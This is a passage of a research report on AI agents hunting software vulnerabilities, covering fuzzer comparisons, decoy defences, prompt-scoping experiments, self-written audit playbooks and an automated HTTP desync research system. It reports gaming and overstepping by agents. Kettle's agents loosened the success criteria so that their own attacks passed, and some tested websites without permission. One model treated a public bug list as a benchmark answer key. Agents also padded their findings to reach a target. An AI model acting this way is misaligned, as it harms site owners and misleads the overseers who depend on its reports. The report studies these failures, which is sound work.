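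The firmware work included a rough test of what happens without such a starting point. When Bajaj and colleagues asked the agent to point out vulnerabilities, it produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong, though they give no counts. Nearly the same request worked on OpenBSD, where the agents had the source code and could run the system to test their ideas. With firmware, the agents had only a compiled image, and testing often required a physical device. The bare prompt seems to work when the agent can easily check its own guesses.

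Bajaj and colleagues chose which regions of XNU and the Windows drivers to examine, and their workflow uses repeated rounds to refine hypotheses. A hypothesis that fails its test can be refined with new evidence and tested again. For the drivers, whose source code is mostly unavailable, the researchers also changed the order of the work so that agents first explored in general terms what the driver does and guessed what might go wrong, without examining the implementation. Agents then received the functions reachable from a location that the researchers had chosen. Agents that skipped the overview fixated on patterns common in reconstructed code, such as reads through pointers, and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose.

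### Big Sleep against a fuzzer

Groß, of Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team, compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and runs them to see whether they crash the engine. Both systems search V8 automatically and take new code into account. The comparison covers April to September 2026, the first six months in which Big Sleep ran automatically.

Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316, but many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration faults with little effect on security. Among reports labelled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95. Groß then removed duplicates and reports of intended behaviour, and kept only bugs for which developers had written at least one fix. That left 45 for Big Sleep, about 47% of its vulnerability reports, and 37 for Fuzzilli, about 21%, so the fuzzer's reports needed much more sorting. Groß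 calls the result roughly a tie. He gives no cost per bug because nobody has tuned either system for cost.

The specific bugs that the two systems reported overlapped by 25%. Groß says this comparison tends to underestimate overlap, presumably in part because a fix for one system's report removes the bug before the other can find it. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

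The gap between these figures greatly changes the estimate of how many bugs both systems missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and the same arithmetic works here. If 25% is the share of the combined list that both systems found, they have about 16 bugs in common. Fuzzilli then found 16 of Big Sleep's 45 bugs, or 36%. If it found the same share of all bugs, its 37 bugs imply a total of about 104, of which the two systems together found 66.

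| Overlap | Found by both | Only Big Sleep | Only Fuzzilli | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 29 | 21 | 38 |
| 60% | 31 | 14 | 6 | 3 |

The estimate assumes that the two systems find bugs independently, which can't be quite right. Easy bugs that both systems find make the estimate too low, while bugs that only one kind of system can reach make it too high. The 60% also comes from a different set of bugs. Still, the calculation shows that we can't infer much about the bugs remaining in V8 from the tie in the headline count. On either figure, the fuzzer found bugs that the model didn't.

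Some of those bugs may lie in older code that Big Sleep's daily review never covered. Others probably reflect how a model searches, which is by reading code and testing only what looks suspicious. A fuzzer doesn't choose its targets this way, so it also exercises code that every reviewer considers sound. Running more copies of the same model helps only partly, because a new starting file changes where an agent looks but not what it finds suspicious.

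Fuzzers also miss some bugs. Most modern ones favour inputs that reach new code and spend less time on code that yields nothing new. Bajaj and colleagues found a Linux kernel bug that had survived four years of such fuzzing because it required two operations to overlap in a very short window, and the fuzzer had no measure of progress until they overlapped. The bug appeared once the team's agent had steered the fuzzer towards the relevant functions. Groß likewise recommends that software vendors use both methods.

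### How an agent's choices go wrong

Duplicates are the most visible waste. Giving each agent a different file reduces them, but several agents can still follow the code to the same flaw. Before it could work at scale, Mozilla needed a system to compare each find with known issues. Such checks can still miss duplicates. Groß describes a report that Google's software filed and closed on the same day, apparently because it duplicated another report whose crash looked slightly different, and the fix for that one had solved both. Some of the bugs that Bajaj and colleagues' model found in XNU were real but already fixed, because Apple's public source code lags behind the version it ships.

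Agents also give up too soon. In the 300 runs that *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* examined, agents formed an average of 32 hypotheses per run and started checking 24. They abandoned 63% of those checks, finishing about nine. They were surely right to drop many of the others, but the runs alone don't show which.

Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that when an agent hunts for memory errors, Mozilla's harness prompts it to keep working until it triggers AddressSanitizer. This produced fewer than 15 false reports, mostly from agents that had changed some condition to get their crash, for instance by switching on a setting meant for testing. The approach has no equivalent for missing permission checks, because nothing signals that the agent has succeeded.

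Agents can also persist with the wrong lead. Mozilla's logs showed agents repeatedly trying to break out of Firefox's protective sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years, but that Mozilla had since closed by changing the browser's design. Bajaj and colleagues' firmware agent reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw because it saw code that set blank keys, and dropped the claim only after recorded traffic showed that the device never used that code.

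In those cases the misleading code was there by accident. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* describes a defence called RedHerring, which deliberately adds safe code that looks vulnerable so that an agent with a fixed budget spends it there. The defender doesn't need to know where the real bugs are.

Each decoy copies the structure of a real, published vulnerability, so outside input appears to flow into a dangerous operation. A model rewrites the copy to match the surrounding program. A condition that no input can meet guards the operation. In one version, the defender multiplies two large secret primes to get N, publishes N and another number A, and lets the input x through only if x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N.

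With N = 15 and A = 2, anyone can check that no square leaves remainder A when divided by N, because the only possible remainders are 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10. When the primes are very large, there are too many remainders to try. The defender can use the secret primes to confirm quickly that no x works, and so that the decoy is harmless. An agent that has only N and A can't easily establish this, because doing so means solving a problem that mathematicians consider hard.

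The researchers tested this on 70 cases from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects. Each case had an original version and a version with five decoys. Five models, running in Claude Code, searched both versions with the same prompt, the same tools, and a limit of three hours and 300 rounds. A bug counted only if the agent submitted an input that crashed the program, and the researchers counted distinct crashes.

Every model found fewer real bugs when decoys were present, with drops ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Agents used 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens on the decoys, and the models that used more had larger drops. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash flagged a possible red herring, yet it kept returning to the same code and submitted five failed attempts to crash the program.

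Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys didn't solve the problem. It still found 37.2% fewer bugs than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also made it find fewer bugs in the original code, presumably because it dismissed some real bugs as decoys.

In one variation, the researchers replaced the decoys with harmless code behind a simple condition that is always false. Agents spent more tokens reading this code than on two weakened versions of the decoy, but it caused them to miss the fewest real bugs. This makes it fairly clear that a distraction has to look like a bug to make agents miss many real ones, because reading extra code takes little effort compared with trying to prove a suspicion.

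The five models were versions of Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, so the results may not carry over to a model like Mythos Preview. The agents also searched differently from the Mythos harness. Each one roamed a whole repository, where five decoys could take up most of its effort. If every file has its own agent, a decoy might waste only the runs that start nearby. But RedHerring attaches its decoys to code that handles outside input, which the Mythos rating ranks highest. The defence also made the source code 13.8% longer, which would give human maintainers more code to deal with.

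### What people still decided

People chose the project in all of these searches, which still allows a rating of A4 for discovery on the scale of Lbath and colleagues. How much else people decided varied widely.

| Search | What picked the code region | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects | The model's rating of each file, then each agent's own reading | The projects, the emphasis on memory errors, the number of runs, and which reports to send to maintainers |
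| Mozilla's harness on Firefox | A target file for each agent | Sandbox escapes as the first goal, the prompts, the rules for sorting results, and every fix |
| Big Sleep on V8 | The latest commits | V8 as the target, the daily schedule, and which bugs to fix |
| Bajaj and colleagues on Windows drivers | The researchers, from a list of input points that agents drew up | The locations, the bug classes, and which reports to believe |
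| Bajaj and colleagues on firmware | Known flaws in components that the agent recognised | The devices, the analysis tools, and the physical testing that the agent asked for |
| Bajaj and colleagues on rewritten libraries | A list of bugs in the original versions | The 24 libraries and the use of old bugs as a guide |
| The decoy study | The agent, anywhere in the repository | The projects, the time limit, and a crash as the only accepted proof |

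People still did most of the work after discovery. For each Mythos Preview report that went through full review, people at Anthropic or an outside firm reproduced the bug, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote to the maintainers. Of the 530 high or critical bugs that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed by late May, maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. When maintainers asked for it, Anthropic also sent bugs without assessing them further, and by late May it had reported 1,129 this way.

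## Does telling an agent where to look help it find more?

Practitioners such as devansh commonly advise narrowing an agent's search. *Vulnerability Research*, a guide from the software company Software Mansion, recommends picking one attack surface, such as a login flow, and naming the bug classes of interest. Controlled tests support some of this advice and contradict other parts, partly because "where to look" covers several kinds of help.

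In the Almanac case, the consultant could give the agent a region to search, such as the export code; a bug class to look for, such as authorization flaws anywhere in the server; or a method that works on any project, such as listing every permission a user can lose and testing what still works afterwards. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but on different software and with different ways of counting, so nobody can rank them on one scale.

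### When the model already has the right code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort describes tests by his company, AISLE, in which all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. He sent each model only the vulnerable function, in a single request with no tools. He also told them that the function handles credentials arriving over the network and that the sender controls one of the lengths. One of the models costs just $0.11 per million tokens.

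The OpenBSD flaw depends on how very large numbers wrap around when the program compares them. Fort graded the models' answers on it from A+, for the one model that reconstructed the whole problem, down to F. The Decoder reports that in Vidoc's separate test of the same flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Software Mansion calls the benefit of a narrow view "peepholing" and concludes that a model's capability matters less than how well the user scopes the task. That conclusion fits the FreeBSD result but not the OpenBSD one, where eight models with the same scope gave answers of very different quality.

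*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Fort's models received a description of the flaw as well as its location. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which is close to the answer for the OpenBSD flaw. He calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an autonomous scan, but argues that a well-designed harness would supply similar context. A harness can supply one function at a time, but it can't determine which function needs the wraparound hint, and trying every hint on every function would multiply both the requests and the false alarms.

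Fort tested fixed code only after a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the fix. Fort then ran the flawed and fixed versions through the models three times each, counting a false alarm whenever a model called the fixed function vulnerable. Six models completed every run.

| Model | Runs that flagged the flawed function | Runs that called the fixed function safe |
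|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last three models reported the bug in both the vulnerable and patched versions, so their perfect detection score doesn't show that they could tell whether the bug was there. They usually argued that a negative length could pass the new check, but the program stores the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative.

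A freshly fixed function is probably the hardest kind of clean code to recognize, since it looks almost the same as the flawed version. Fort didn't measure the false-positive rate on ordinary functions, which is the rate that matters for a search. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms, since a sweep covers far more sound functions than flawed ones.

Fort had already tested for false alarms with a short, safe Java program that looks vulnerable to database injection. The program puts the user's input in a list and then picks a different, constant item from it. Fort tried more than 25 models, and most reported a flaw. GPT-OSS-20b got this one right after failing all three runs on the fixed FreeBSD function, while GPT-OSS-120b passed on the FreeBSD function but failed here. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have since passed it.

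### When the model has to find the code

In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite arrangement, giving agents the bug class but not the region to search. Their 500 tasks each come from a real flaw in one of 290 open-source projects. The agent receives a generic description of a bug class, such as improper handling of input in a web page, and can run up to 15 read-only commands to search the project. It then names the files it thinks contain the flaw.

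The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The correct answer is the source files that the developers changed in their fix. If the fix changed three files and the agent names four, two of them correct, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.57.

The best of 27 models had an average score of 0.229. On 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file. Scores were lower on larger projects and when the relevant code was more spread out. Those are the cases where having a person choose the region should help most.

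The figure understates what an agent can do with more resources. These agents couldn't run the program, and 15 commands is a tiny budget next to the campaigns on OpenBSD and Firefox. The scoring also gives no credit to an agent that finds a different but real flaw of the same class. However, the agents already knew to suspect that bug class, which an autonomous search would have to work out.

Priyanshu and colleagues also tested each agent on the fixed version of the project, where the right response is to report nothing. Models that were good at finding the flawed files often named files in the fixed version too. But an agent that runs out of commands gets full marks on this half of the test, so a high score there may come from an agent that never commits to an answer.

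Fort's models were given the region to search and the benchmark's agents weren't, but the models and bugs also differed, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the value of a region hint. *BountyBench* (2025), a set of tasks drawn from real bug bounties, varies the hint for the same task. Agents get no hint, the bug class, or the class and a title, but these variations don't isolate the effect of naming the region. Heelan's experiment is the closest to a direct comparison because the same model looked for the same bug, first in one handler and then in all of them.

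### Naming the kind of bug

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on bug classes. Agents audited git2, a Rust package that lets programs use the C library libgit2. Rust's protection against memory errors doesn't extend to C code, so developers of packages like git2 have to write an interface that no ordinary Rust program can misuse. If they get a rule wrong, a program that looks safe can read freed memory. Momeu and Sen call any such outcome undefined behaviour.

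They ran 24 audits, which produced 838 findings and cost $87 in total. Two models took part, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the closed Claude Opus 5.5, both in the Claude Code harness. Only one text file changed between conditions. It was either empty or contained one or all of these pieces of guidance:

- a list of objectives, with an instruction to audit only the ones the user names, which were undefined behaviour, incomplete documentation of unsafe functions, and differences from the C library's behaviour
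- a list of nine hazards that commonly lead to undefined behaviour, offered as a starting point
- triage rules, which ask for one cause per finding and stored evidence for each
- a target of 25 good findings before the audit counts as finished

The agents could read the web, including the project's public list of reported bugs. In 15 of its 18 audits, the open model wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark, and in several it treated the reported bugs as the answer key. Momeu and Sen therefore measured discovery by counting only distinct defects that nobody had reported publicly.

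| Model and guidance | Unknown defects in each audit | Distinct unknown defects over three audits | Mean cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, none | 18, 0, 14 | 23 | $0.93 |
| Open, three objectives only | 7, 1, 5 | 7 | $0.47 |
| Open, hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 26 | $1.44 |
| Open, triage rules | 2, 7, 9 | 14 | $0.52 |
| Open, target | 30, 30, 22 | 38 | $3.02 |
| Open, all guidance | 14, 20, 18 | 25 | $2.87 |
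| Closed, none | 15, 19, 28 | 32 | $9.46 |
| Closed, all guidance | 12, 18, 16 | 26 | $10.20 |

The numerical target helped the open model most, although it contains no information about where the bugs are. It mostly made the agent keep working. Audits with the target found about 2.6 times as many unknown defects as unguided audits and cost about 3.2 times as much, so each defect cost about 20% more.

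Momeu and Sen suggest, without having tested it, that repeating an audit is a better use of money than lengthening one. Neither option is clearly better in their figures. Three unguided audits cost $2.79 in total and found 23 distinct defects, while a single audit with the target cost $3.02 and found 27 on average. Both options look better than paying for the stronger model. Three open-model audits with the target cost about as much as one unguided audit by the closed model, and found 38 defects, compared with the closed model's average of 21.

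The target also led agents to pad their reports. Only about a third of their findings met the triage rules, and one audit split a single cause into ten findings. The rules alone raised the share of usable findings to 78%, from 31% with no guidance. But the agents found fewer unknown defects, because an agent that has to prove each finding and has no reason to continue stops early.

### Why narrowing the search hurt

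Restricting the open model to three objectives cut the number of distinct, previously unknown defects it found from 23 to 7. But Momeu and Sen also conclude that agents look only where someone points them. The documentation of an unsafe function should state every condition a caller must meet, and no unguided audit found a previously unknown defect in such documentation. When this class of defect was named, both models looked for it and demonstrated a few examples, at most three per audit.

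These results are compatible because the instruction both added a class of defect that the agents would otherwise have ignored and excluded all the others. In Momeu and Sen's breakdown by class, the unguided open model found 102 real defects across the three audits, including publicly known ones, and the restricted one found 57. Crashes, leaks and other kinds that the instruction had excluded accounted for 33 of the 45 lost. Undefined behaviour, which the unguided agents already looked for, fell only from 54 to 48.

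Naming a class therefore helps when the agent wouldn't have thought of it. Momeu and Sen tried three more classes, with one audit of the closed model for each: needless unsafe code, unidiomatic code, and interfaces that are easy to misuse. Each audit produced 28 to 56 findings, and the judge rated none false. No unguided audit had reported anything of these kinds. However, about a third of the findings were trivial, and few would interest someone hunting for vulnerabilities. The default classes already include most of what that person is looking for, and restricting the audit to one class mostly loses findings.

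Software Mansion's sample prompt tells the agent to audit for one class "ONLY" and, in effect, to report nothing else. The guide also recommends working through the classes one by one, which would recover what each restricted run ignores but take many more runs. Momeu and Sen built a compromise that needs fewer runs into CRUSTIFY, their auditing system. It gives the agent objectives and a target, but also lists any defect the agent notices outside that scope. They dropped the list of hazards, which had made the three audits more alike without improving the best one. CRUSTIFY found 284 defects in 16 widely used packages, and maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 that Momeu and Sen reported. Of those packages, git2 is the only one they also audited without guidance.

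### How far to trust the numbers

Everything in the table comes from one package, and Momeu and Sen developed their guidance in pilot rounds on that same package. Each condition has three audits, and the unguided open model's results of 18, 0 and 14 show how much identical runs can differ. Momeu and Sen ran no statistical tests. If the target made no difference, all three audits given the target would still beat all three unguided ones by chance one time in 20. With five kinds of guidance each compared against none, the probability that at least one would do this by chance is as high as one in four. The extra time and money the agents spent make a real effect from the target more likely than that figure suggests, but the evidence for the other differences is weaker.

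The judge was also a model, Claude Fable 5.2, which read each finding without knowing which condition had produced it and rated only one of the 838 false. The second scorer was Opus 5.5, which had written some of the findings, and no person graded any. The two agreed on 47 of 50 randomly chosen findings, but for the documentation defects, the judge called 14 of 17 trivial and the second scorer called 14 of 17 real. Even the modest benefit of naming that class therefore depends on which scorer's ratings are used. Agents also reran the stored programs for a random sample of findings, and 31 of 33 fully reproduced their results, so the low false rate doesn't rest only on the judge's ratings.

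By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that models generally detected more flaws in web applications when the prompt named specific types than when it was open-ended. Open-ended prompts also produced more clutter, including one report by Claude with 48 findings. Claude did best with the specific prompts, but MiniMax did best with a simple general prompt and worst with the detailed specific one.

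The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A detection rate measures how many flaws on a known list the model reports. A prompt that names the right class rules out many wrong answers, and the model isn't penalised for missing other kinds of flaw. Momeu and Sen counted unknown defects of any kind, so a restriction could help only if it improved the search within the remaining classes. The first measure suits someone checking a server for injection flaws, and the second suits someone who wants to know what is wrong with the server.

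### Teaching a method

General advice might avoid this trade-off, because it doesn't tell the agent which code or bug class to favour. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOHUNT, a system in which agents write such advice for themselves. It starts with an empty text file, the playbook. One agent audits a project that has a known flaw, a second compares the audit report with the published advisory, and a third revises the playbook to correct the mistakes. The system then tests the revision against the version it would replace on the next batch of projects.

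The playbooks were developed on 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025, and Wang and colleagues tested the final versions on 371 advisories from the first four months of 2026. An agent got credit for a case only if it identified the same component and root cause as the advisory, so finding a different serious flaw counted as a miss.

| Agent | Cases found, empty playbook | With the playbook GPT-5.4 wrote | With the playbook GLM-5.1 wrote |
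|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | not tested | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 7 | 17 |

The result that attracted attention was GLM-5.1's lead over Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, by 42 cases (11.3%) to 34 (9.2%) out of 371. Chance alone could produce a lead of about that size between two equally good systems. The systems also differed in model, harness and workflow, and GLM-5.1 was already two cases ahead with an empty playbook, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of playbooks.

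The fair comparison is between GLM-5.1 with an empty playbook and with the evolved one, which helped it find only six more cases. Wang and colleagues report that in 2% to 7% of cases, an agent found the flaw with the empty playbook but missed it with the evolved one. Only GLM-5.1 had found enough flaws unaided to lose 7% of the 371 cases. If the 7% is its figure, then with the evolved playbook it missed about 26 of its original 36 cases and found about 32 others. Some of that turnover would happen between any two runs, as Momeu and Sen's audits show. Even so, the playbook would have changed which bugs the agent found much more than how many, and the two runs together would have found about 68.

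The other models' gains are larger and harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 went from 6 cases to 23, all with a working demonstration. The playbook it wrote limits the agent to between three and six kinds of component at a time and requires it to reject anything it can't demonstrate. Reviewers sampled 25 of the agent's serious findings that didn't match the advisory and judged none of them false, compared with 5 of 17 before. A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a false-finding rate of around 10%.

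GLM-5.1's playbook took the opposite approach. It includes more than thirty instructions to list everything or keep auditing, and it requires another sweep after certain discoveries. These instructions resemble Momeu and Sen's numerical target. The playbook was also the better one for the two small Qwen models, which apparently benefited from being told when not to stop. About 45% of the sampled findings that matched no advisory were false, with or without the playbook.

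Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's gains mainly to better judgement of its own findings rather than better choices about where to look. That seems right for GLM-5.1 too. Its working demonstrations rose from 18 to 31, while its matches without any runtime evidence fell from 18 to 3.

These results call for caution because GPT-5.4 judged all of them, including its own, and each playbook came from a single training run. Advisories record what people have already found and reported, so agents that learned from them may have learned to search in the same places. No one tested a playbook written by an expert, either. In Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security*, Wang explains that such a baseline is hard to obtain because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary. EVOHUNT shows that a written procedure can help a fixed model,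 but leaves open whether people would write a better one.

### Do hints matter less as models improve?

Momeu and Sen's results suggest that guidance can partly substitute for a stronger model. With no guidance, the closed model found about twice as many unknown defects per audit as the open one. With all the guidance, the open model averaged 17 and the closed one 15, and the open model cost about a quarter as much per defect. The guidance didn't raise the closed model's count. When Momeu and Sen asked it for at least 60 findings, it filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes.

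In EVOHUNT, too, the agent that found the most unaided gained the least in proportion. GLM-5.1 improved by about a sixth, while the others at least tripled their scores or came close with their better playbook. But a model's unaided score can differ from its general strength. GPT-5.4 started with 6 cases, while one of the small Qwen models started with more, though Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a different harness. An agent may also score low because it stops early, which a sentence telling it to continue fixes.

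Hints about effort and procedure are therefore the most likely to lose their value, since developers can build persistence into the model or the harness. The estimate from Heelan's data showed that naming a region of code saves money. It should keep doing so for as long as agents have to read code to search it, though the savings will shrink as reading gets cheaper. Naming a neglected bug class still changed the behaviour of Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available. Without guidance, it never questioned the documentation of an unsafe function.

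A restrictive hint may do more harm as models improve, because a stronger model can find more defects outside the hint's limits. Over three audits, Opus 5.5 found 32 distinct, previously unknown defects when Momeu and Sen gave it no guidance and 26 when they gave it all their guidance, including a restriction to three objectives. They never gave it the restriction by itself, so other parts of the guidance could explain the drop.

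## Can agents think up the hypotheses too?

Most of the hypotheses agents formed in these searches were new examples of familiar mistakes, such as a missing permission check in a particular function. The idea behind Copy Fail was less familiar, and a person supplied it. Inventing a technique is harder still, because the technique has to be new and work against many programs. Kettle, who directs research at PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing websites, built a system called the HTTP Terminator to try this and published the results in August 2026.

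### What the system looked for

Large websites often use a front-end server that collects requests from many visitors and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. As PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* explains, version 1.1 of HTTP, the protocol for web requests, puts no marker between one request and the next and offers several ways to state a request's length. If the two servers calculate different lengths for a request, part of it can end up in the next visitor's request. This is called a desync attack. In a severe case, the site can no longer match responses to visitors, and the attacker receives other people's pages and login credentials.

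According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle picked this subject, which he had studied for four years, so that he could tell if the system presented public knowledge as a new technique. He also treated an idea as only a lead until it worked on someone else's live website. A model that reads a server's source code can easily find odd behaviour, but a desync needs two servers to disagree, and many oddities don't cause one in any realistic pairing.

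The system has four stages, modelled on how Kettle himself works. Ideation produces hypotheses, and evaluation tests them on real sites. The third stage, which he calls weaponization, proves that a confirmed idea can do real harm to a particular site. In the last stage, the cascade, each discovery becomes the starting point for more.

### The rediscovery test

Kettle first looked for an idea that the best models had trouble generating. He chose a technique he had invented and tested but never published, so the models couldn't have learned it from his writing.

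The technique detects whether a front-end server rewrites what visitors send. Almost every server rejects a header (a labelled line at the top of a request) that is too long. Suppose the back-end's limit is 1,000 characters. If a tester puts two unusual characters in the header and the longest header the site accepts is 992 characters, the front-end must have expanded those two characters to ten. Kettle calls this the protocol ruler because it uses the back-end's limit to measure the change.

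| What Kettle gave the models | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question about how to detect that a front-end transforms input | The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | 0% |
| A narrower question, about one kind of character, that ruled out a common but often unavailable solution | The same | 5% |
| An older technique as inspiration | The same | 0% |
| The same inspiration | Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

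Kettle had actually derived the ruler from the older technique, which tests whether a server tries to contact a named machine by comparing how long it takes to respond to a name of legal length and to one that is a character too long. The useful part was the length limit, but the models consistently proposed timing tests. Kettle calls this over-anchoring, meaning that a model builds its answer around whatever is in the prompt, including the parts that don't matter. He concluded that every extra sentence in a prompt carries some risk of this. Over-anchoring might also explain why the list of hazards that Momeu and Sen gave their agents made the audits more alike.

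The percentages are less reliable than the explanation. Kettle doesn't say how many times he ran each prompt. If he ran each one 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail every run more than a third of the time, so the drop from 5% to 0% could be chance. The wrong answers are better evidence because the same mistake kept appearing in them. He also gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol without the inspiration, so we can't tell how much of the 30% came from a better model and how much from the example.

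Both of the more successful prompts contained some of Kettle's expertise. He had to know which characters were worth testing and which obvious solution to exclude to ask the narrower question, and he had to know that the older technique was a useful starting point to offer it. An operator who had never thought of the ruler would have had little reason to choose either prompt.

Still, as Heelan said of his own runs, a low success rate is tolerable if there is a good way to check the answers. At a 5% success rate, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 30%, nine attempts are enough.

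### Thirty thousand ideas from old documents

Kettle first tried to generate desync ideas with a single prompt that asked only for new techniques. He left out the usual names for this kind of attack to discourage the models from repeating what they had read, but the attempt still failed. The first suggestion was an old trick, and many others seemed to come straight from his own published work. Even the best ones weren't original, though they were obscure enough that a newcomer might have mistaken them for new techniques. Kettle considers this a hazard for anyone who uses AI to explore an unfamiliar field.

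Repeating the same prompt 10,000 times wouldn't have produced 10,000 different ideas, so Kettle put a different piece of text in each prompt, just as Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file. The text came from RFCs, the public documents that specify how web and email software should behave. Researchers have long read them for ideas. Kettle cut 138 of them into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, and each prompt told the model to base one to five ideas on its fragment. After removing duplicates, he had about 30,000 ideas.

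This arrangement makes over-anchoring useful, because a model that relies too heavily on its prompt will produce varied ideas if the prompt is different each time. The fragments are also short, so each prompt contains little else for the model to anchor on.

Some fragments were far more useful than others. One led to an idea that worked on a single website, which had an unusual combination of front-end products. Another, about how to read a certain kind of response, led to the project's most successful idea, which exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank. Kettle says he would never have given this fragment much attention, because it didn't concern requests and he had never seen the setting in question cause a desync. The model's own version of the idea failed on every site, but a simpler version worked on several makes of server.

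Kettle had planned to feed the system other material, including mailing lists and public bug reports, but the specifications produced so many findings that he moved on to the next stage.

### Why the check mattered more than the ideas

If a person needed 20 minutes to test each of the 30,000 ideas, one round would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Kettle wrote a program that ran around the clock on one rented machine and tested ideas against 30,000 websites whose owners allow security testing, through bug bounties or similar programmes. It sent each site less than one request per second. About 700 sites, or 2.3%, were vulnerable.

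To test a candidate idea, the program takes an ordinary request that always gets the same response, tries the idea over a separate connection, and checks whether the response to the ordinary request changes. One visitor's traffic should never affect another's, so any change is suspicious. The test doesn't depend on what the altered response looks like, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle has never heard of. AddressSanitizer gave Anthropic's agents a similar signal for memory errors.

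Kettle calls the evaluation strategy the most important part of such a system. A check that raises false alarms will make the good results hard to find, while one that is too specific will find only what its designer expected. The faults in his system and his repairs are better evidence for this than his argument, because they show what happened to the same ideas under different checks.

A fault in the test program broke every request of a particular type. Kettle discovered it after two human collaborators broke into a login server that his system should already have found. After he fixed the fault, the system confirmed many ideas that it had generated months earlier and that the test had wrongly rejected. One of them worked on most of a bank's public servers, and while proving this, the system accidentally obtained a working API key, a credential that programs use to identify themselves.

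Another fault proved useful when it garbled an idea and the resulting request made an investment website leak the contents of its memory. The system detected the leak only because it also happened to change the response code. Kettle realised that his program was provoking many kinds of dangerous behaviour and ignoring everything except desyncs, so he added rules that flag strange-looking responses. The rules led him to a server that answered one request with two responses, which he considers a new class of desync, though he hasn't been able to exploit it.

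He then refined the rules to look for more cases like that, and the new rules flagged a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used front-end program. The idea came from a model that had generated a different kind of attack from the one it was told to produce, and a random alteration then changed that attack further. The developers have since fixed the flaw. The original check would have been more likely to discard the result.

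Mistakes in evaluation can also go unnoticed. In a side project, Kettle had an agent think up 16 ways to make one difficult attack more reliable, and the system tested them all automatically. Only one passed, but it removed the main obstacle on every site with a suitable back-end. Kettle was surprised that the other 15 failed, but he moved on before finding out why. Since his program had already rejected sound ideas for months, some of the 15 may have been sound too.

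The agents were much worse at judging results than at producing ideas. In the third stage, even the strongest models made beginners' mistakes, such as taking normal server behaviour for a vulnerability, and better instructions didn't help. Kettle let them write the attacks but had fixed code, which they couldn't edit, decide whether the attacks succeeded. They found ways around that too, such as describing the victim's expected response so loosely that the attacker's own response matched it. He says that once he had blocked these tricks, the system produced no false positives. Some agents also switched to websites that they had no permission to test, so the list of authorised sites did not reliably limit what they tested.

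Kettle came to think that "autonomous or human" was the wrong way to describe the design, because ordinary code could take over much of the work from both agents and people. In his published blueprint, he tells other researchers to settle the objective and the evaluation strategy before looking for sources of ideas. Accordingly, he advises those who don't want to compete with machines to choose subjects where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

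### How shared-parser confusion arose

For every discovery, Kettle asks how he could detect similar behaviour elsewhere and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. He tried to automate this. For each confirmed idea, his system gave a model the evidence and the fragment that had inspired the idea. It then asked for up to three explanations, any wider security implications, and an extrapolation "to the logical extreme". The models made small connections but struggled with bigger ones that Kettle could see.

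New desync ideas from this stage went straight back into evaluation and led to only a few minor findings. Kettle suspects that the original 30,000 had already covered most of these ideas. The models also suggested other kinds of attacks. The program could test only for desyncs, so he reviewed these himself and thought three were worth pursuing. Two remain leads that he hasn't been able to turn into real attacks.

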